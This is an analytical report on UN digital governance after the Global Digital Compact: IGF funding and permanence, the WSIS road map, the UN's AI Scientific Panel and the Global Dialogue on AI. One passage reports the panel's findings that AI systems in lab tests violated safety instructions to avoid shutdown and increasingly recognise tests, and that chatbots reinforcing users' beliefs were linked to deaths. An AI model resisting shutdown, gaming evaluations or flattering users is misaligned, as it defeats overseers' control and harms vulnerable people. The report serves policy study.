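DESA brought experts from governments, companies, civil society and the technical community to New York on 14 and 15 April 2026 to discuss how to run a permanent IGF. UN DESA's *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026) summarises the points on which they broadly agreed. They expected the regular budget to provide only partial support, with voluntary contributions still paying for most of the staff, premises and activities. They suggested approaching more telecoms and technology companies, and holding the forum at a UN regional headquarters in any year when no country offers to host.

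At the April webinar, Craig Stanley-Adamson of the UK government defended voluntary contributions as part of the Forum's past success, while Mona Gaballa of the Internet Society wanted more predictable funding. Compulsory dues would protect the Forum from donors who change their minds but expose it to the UN's budget crisis. IISD reported that the 2026 budget cut Secretariat posts by almost 19%. The trust fund's reserve, which equalled about twenty months of spending at the end of 2025, could cover a gap in donations, though a larger secretariat would use it up faster.

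It is unclear whether Guterres submitted the funding proposal that states had invited. The UN Fifth Committee's *List of documents relating to the proposed programme plan and budget* for 2027 includes no separate paper on the IGF. This is weak evidence that he did not, because the list has gaps and any money for the Forum could be in DESA's section of the budget.

Muhammad Shabbir worries in CircleID's *The First Casualty* that services for people with disabilities will suffer first. Early in 2026 the UN Office at Geneva moved to withdraw captioning and sign language interpretation from the March sessions of two human rights bodies, including the committee on disability rights. Funding returned after public complaints, 20 days before the sessions were due to open. The IGF also depends on these kinds of services.

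For the dialogue among governments, the experts preferred to adapt existing parts of the Forum, such as its high-level sessions and the ministerial events that host countries organize the day before it opens, with governments advising on what they need. This would be cheap and would avoid a separate intergovernmental track. However, Cassa and Esterhuysen argue that the G77's request deserves a substantive response, "not just an additional slot in the annual forum's programme", and the experts' plan could easily end up as just another slot. New sessions alone will not provide the training, financial support and years of building trust with national authorities that, according to Chafic Chaya of the Lebanese IGF, meaningful participation takes.

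The experts also proposed "policy labs", small groups that would look at one emerging issue and write a short paper with practical options. They suggested a one-year pilot. At the webinar, Jordan Carter of .AU similarly proposed taking one concrete question, such as age limits for social media, setting out the options and trade-offs, and sending the result to the people who will decide. Trying this seems a better test of the Forum's usefulness than reforming its committees again.

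### The joint road map

UNGIS delivered its road map on time. ITU, UNESCO and the UN's regional commission for Western Asia (ESCWA) developed the first ideas, according to UNGIS's (2026) summary of a coordination meeting. Members and observers then had two weeks to comment, and the draft reached the CSTD a month before its April 2026 session.

UNGIS's *Draft Joint Implementation Road Map for WSIS–GDC Coherence* (2026) is mostly an inventory. It matches the Compact's themes with WSIS action lines. Data governance, for example, is matched with C3 (access to information), C6 (the legal and policy environment) and C10 (ethics). It then lists each existing body's contributions and gives a calendar up to the 2027 review. ITU keeps the database of WSIS projects, UNGIS keeps the table that links the two agendas, and ODET keeps the portal for tracking the Compact. The draft sets no measurable targets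 and has no budget. It doesn't mention DESA by name, although it includes the IGF as a platform for discussion.

Under paragraph 113 of the resolution, the facilitators must next do the more demanding work of writing a road map for each action line, and must report to the CSTD in 2027. In the fields it leads, such as e-government, DESA will have to say what the Compact requires.

CSTD's *Consultation on the Joint Implementation Road Map by UNGIS* (2026) records that governments discussed the draft on 21 April 2026. Switzerland called it a first version and asked for a "2.0" with clearer responsibilities and measurable outcomes. The UK also wanted more detail, and both countries supported giving UNGIS an advisory group of non-governmental participants. Italy, speaking for the EU, said the next step was to move from mapping to implementation. Switzerland and Austria also wanted UNGIS and the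 Working Group on Digital Technologies to cooperate more closely.

Portugal had a more basic objection, that the draft gave parts of the WSIS system a more central role than states had agreed in December. UNGIS, which is not neutral on the question, describes WSIS in the draft as the primary global framework for digital cooperation.

A few months after calling the exercise redundant, ODET described the draft as an excellent basis for further work. It asked UNGIS to look beyond WSIS to other parts of the UN, including the annual forum on science, technology and innovation. These comments were friendlier than those it made in 2025 but consistent with them, since a wider map makes WSIS less central.

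The CSTD session ended with a request to develop the road map in more detail, according to UNCTAD (2026). In July, member states came closer to the UNGIS view in ECOSOC's *Assessment of the progress made in the implementation of and follow-up to* (2026), calling the WSIS vision the foundation for aligning the WSIS system with the Compact's implementation.

### The 2027 review and DESA's position as host

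Under the UNGIS calendar, the CSTD is due to receive the action line road maps in April 2027. The next IGF and the WSIS Forum should both take place in June, three months before the General Assembly session that will review the Compact. The IGF therefore has only one more annual meeting after Nairobi in which to prepare its contribution. William Lee of the Australian government told the April webinar that the IGF had to show its value before the review.

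Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will be responsible for the progress report that states will base the review on. The Compact has no scheduled review after 2027, whereas WSIS has progress reports every two years and another high-level review in 2035. States could use the 2027 meeting to merge the Compact's follow-up into the WSIS cycle or to extend it as a separate process. In resolution 80/173, they only encouraged the meeting to consider how well the two processes fit together.

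DESA's position is less certain than paragraph 99 suggests. UN80, the reform and savings programme that Guterres launched in March 2025, has produced several ideas for mergers. That May, Reuters reported on an internal memo that suggested grouping dozens of UN entities under four departments, one of them for sustainable development, where DESA's work would most naturally fit. The Fifth Committee's list for 2027 still has separate budget sections for economic and social affairs and for trade and development, so Guterres did not include a merger of DESA and UNCTAD in that budget. If a later Secretary-General merged DESA with another body, the IGF secretariat would probably move to the successor department. The Forum would remain permanent unless the General Assembly decided otherwise.

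The January 2026 order to withdraw from DESA also affects the Forum, whose secretariat is part of the department. US agencies may stop attending or funding the Forum, but the order doesn't bind US companies and technical organizations, which can still take part and give to the trust fund. If the US also withholds its UN dues, the UN's regular budget will have less money for the secretariat, and the Forum will depend even more on voluntary donors.

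## The Compact's AI provisions and who carries them out

In the Compact's chapter on AI (paragraphs 50 to 63), states committed to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (paragraph 56). They also called on standards organizations to work together and promised to help developing countries build, use and govern AI. In paragraph 63, they asked the Secretary-General for a report on voluntary ways to fund that help.

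The chapter contains no binding rules for governments or AI companies and leaves out military uses. A draft of the resolution that set up the panel and the dialogue described the Compact's commitments as non-military (UN, 2025), and states kept that limit for both bodies in the final version. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres called for controls on autonomous weapons when he opened the first dialogue in July 2026. The dialogue has no mandate to discuss such weapons.

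### From the zero draft to the final text

The zero draft's AI clauses, paragraphs 43 to 51 in the copy from Digital Watch, were more specific than the text that states adopted.

| | Zero draft | Adopted Compact | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Reports every six months, with early warnings if necessary | Assessments of impacts, risks and opportunities, with no schedule | One report a year, plus thematic briefs |
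| Dialogue | Yearly, among experts, including some from government AI safety institutes | Governments and all stakeholders, alongside existing UN meetings | Yearly, for up to two days |
| Money | A global fund with a target of $100 million at launch in 2025 | A report on voluntary financing options | A proposal for a fund of $1–3 billion |

The dialogue changed most. The zero draft described a meeting of specialists, including some from the government institutes that test advanced AI models, to compare risk management methods and promote safety standards. The adopted version gives every government a seat, which is fairer, but a meeting of that size is poorly suited to comparing test methods.

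The clause on standards created no new body. ITU, which writes technical standards, does much of the UN's work on the clause. Its AI for Good summit in July 2026 included a workshop on AI benchmarks, based on the work of an ITU study group.

### The Scientific Panel

The General Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and keep doing so if appointed. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

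ITU, ODET and UNESCO reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026), and Guterres recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly. The panel's members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist, as co-chairs.

The US asked for a recorded vote on the appointments of 12 February 2026, which would otherwise have been a formality. The UN press account records 117 votes in favour, 2 against (the US and Paraguay) and 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 member states did not register a vote. The US representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle"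 technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The US had not forced a vote six months earlier, when the Assembly created both bodies.

Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted the vote and said developing countries needed a fair part in shaping AI governance. Spain argued that AI makes countries so dependent on one another that no state can build the necessary rules alone.

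The American objection is weak against the panel, which can only summarize existing research and may not prescribe policy. It is stronger as a warning about what the two bodies could become. The G77 explained in its reply why developing countries want a forum where they have a seat, but it didn't show that the UN is good at assessing AI. The panel has two members each from the United States, China and Germany, the maximum for one country.

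Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, alleging close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. The UK urged the panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to represent 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says that governments need assessments that take political realities into account, but scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones.

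Funding is another threat to the panel's independence. States told the Secretary-General to support the panel and the dialogue "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. A conflict does not in itself break the panel's rules, which require disclosure. But individual members' disclosures would reveal little about a funder of the panel as a whole, so the rule on publishing contributions is probably the more important safeguard.

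No UN office has a clear legal claim to run the panel. The resolution refers only to "appropriate Secretariat support" that draws on the whole UN system, including the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which ITU and UNESCO lead. Neither ODET nor DESA appears in the resolution.

### What the panel found

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. The United Nations expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. The findings represent a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point.

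The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI development is extremely concentrated. The US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, and companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. They depend on systems they can't inspect or fully adapt to local needs.

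The panel concluded that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognizing tests, which makes the results harder to trust. The panel linked several severe mental health incidents, including deaths, to chatbots that reinforce whatever a user believes. The panel also found dozens of governance instruments in use around the world but little measurement of whether they work.

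The panel's central problem is timing. Policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that rate held, the tasks would become roughly three to eight times as long between annual reports. With the six-monthly reports in the zero draft, they would have become about two to three times as long between reports.

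Thematic briefs can partly fill the gap. The panel has begun to publish them, according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The co-chairs can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicize the evidence. This keeps to the panel's mandate and gives the US less to object to, but it leaves policy questions to the dialogue, which cannot make decisions.

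### The Global Dialogue

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, just before the AI for Good summit. The co-chairs were El Salvador's and Estonia's ambassadors to the UN, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. Delegations came from 163 of the 193 member states, though the UN's *FAQ* describes the event as bringing together all of them. More than 3,000 people attended, including six heads of state or government and over 60 ministers. The subject, the novelty and the nearby summit probably explain the turnout, since the dialogue has no more power than the IGF, which struggles to attract ministers.

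The preparations drew 1,532 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The programme accommodated both priorities by giving each its own cluster of sessions. The other two clusters covered human rights and the wider effects of AI on society.

ITU, UNESCO, ODET and the Secretary-General's executive office form the joint secretariat, so ODET shares the work on one of the Compact's most visible products. ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin said that her agency and UNESCO had coordinated the secretariat for the first dialogue. The US has announced that it will leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026, but it is staying in ITU.

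López and Tammsaar published their summary in September. They saw agreement emerging on four points:

- AI has great promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and particularly the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

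Few governments would dispute the first three. The fourth comes closer to what the United States objects to, but it only describes the UN as a place to meet and gives it no authority over anyone. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which covers most of what states would have to settle in a negotiation. The co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, and states did not negotiate it.

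In January, NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against two days of scripted national statements. It proposed six outcomes for the first two dialogues, including a global framework for evaluating the most advanced AI and a declaration on information integrity. Tanner and colleagues summarize a discussion in which some participants found the Geneva talks abstract and the way forward unclear. Others thought the talks were the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence AI governance.

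The UN defends the lack of negotiation as a deliberate choice that lets countries take part on an equal footing and build shared understanding from year to year. That is a reasonable case for a first meeting, especially for states not invited to the smaller summits. It is less convincing as an explanation of how the dialogue will change what companies or powerful governments do. The UN also counts more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives on the dialogue's Partnerships Hub, but these are voluntary and some may have happened anyway.

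Governments are also building alternatives to the UN process. The US sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva, where she spoke about adoption and economic growth. Less than two weeks earlier, Washington had hosted a summit of Pax Silica, its own initiative on technology supply chains, and signed a joint statement on AI with 34 other countries. El Salvador joined Pax Silica there while its ambassador was preparing to co-chair the UN dialogue. The US evidently objects to the UN's role, since it organizes international cooperation on AI elsewhere. Later in July, China hosted a conference in Shanghai at which 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

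The second dialogue is set for New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, appointed in October 2026, are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because paragraph 8 of resolution 79/325 requires them to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into the 2027 review of the Compact. This will be the closest the process has come to a negotiation, and the US may well resist it.

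The General Assembly can decide at the review whether to continue the panel and the dialogue. The panel members' terms run until February 2029, but states have not scheduled another dialogue after the one in New York.

### Capacity-building and who would pay for it

The report that states requested in paragraph 63 appeared in July 2025 as document A/79/966. It sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity (tier 0) to those that develop AI (tier 4), according to Digital Watch's summary, *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion, ten to thirty times the figure in the zero draft. Over two to four years, the fund would help some countries move from tier 0 to tier 1, with basic skills, data, computing power and a national strategy,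 and help some others reach tier 2.

Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the core money. Guterres also suggested that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. To raise $1 billion in a year, the platforms would have to apply this to between $2 trillion and $10 trillion of transactions:

$1 billion ÷ 0.0005 = $2 trillion

$1 billion ÷ 0.0001 = $10 trillion

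Companies have no obligation to pay, so this looks optimistic. Other options include bonds backed by donors' future pledges, debt forgiveness in return for spending on AI capacity, and joint financing with development banks. A coordination platform for existing funders would be cheaper and probably easier to agree on, but it would not itself add money.

A year later, at the Geneva dialogue, Guterres was still pressing for the fund, but he announced a Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, a network of centres that the UN supports. The UN did not name a lead agency in its account of the announcement.

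In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution that concluded the WSIS+20 review. On AI, it mostly repeated the Compact and acknowledged the panel and the dialogue, but paragraph 86 assigned the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI to map the UN's existing AI training and support programmes, find the gaps and help to fill them, partly through a fellowship for government officials. The group was to report to the first dialogue. Richardson's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* describes the launch of a "UN AI Resource Hub" on the second day in Geneva, but it is unclear whether the hub was the group's response to the assignment.

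### DESA's part

DESA has no assigned role in the panel and is not in the dialogue's joint secretariat. Paragraph 86 gives it an indirect role, because the working group must consult the action line facilitators, and DESA leads on e-government and two other lines. The IGF has a Policy Network on AI, a multistakeholder group that has written reports on AI governance since 2023. It can send its conclusions to the panel or the dialogue, but neither has to use them. DESA's expertise is in how governments use AI, which it covers in the E-Government Survey and in its advice to ministries. This is a modest field compared with the safety of advanced models, but it is close to the capacity-building that governments ranked first. The second dialogue takes place back-to-back with the UN's annual forum on science, technology and innovation, a field in which DESA already helps to coordinate UN agencies.
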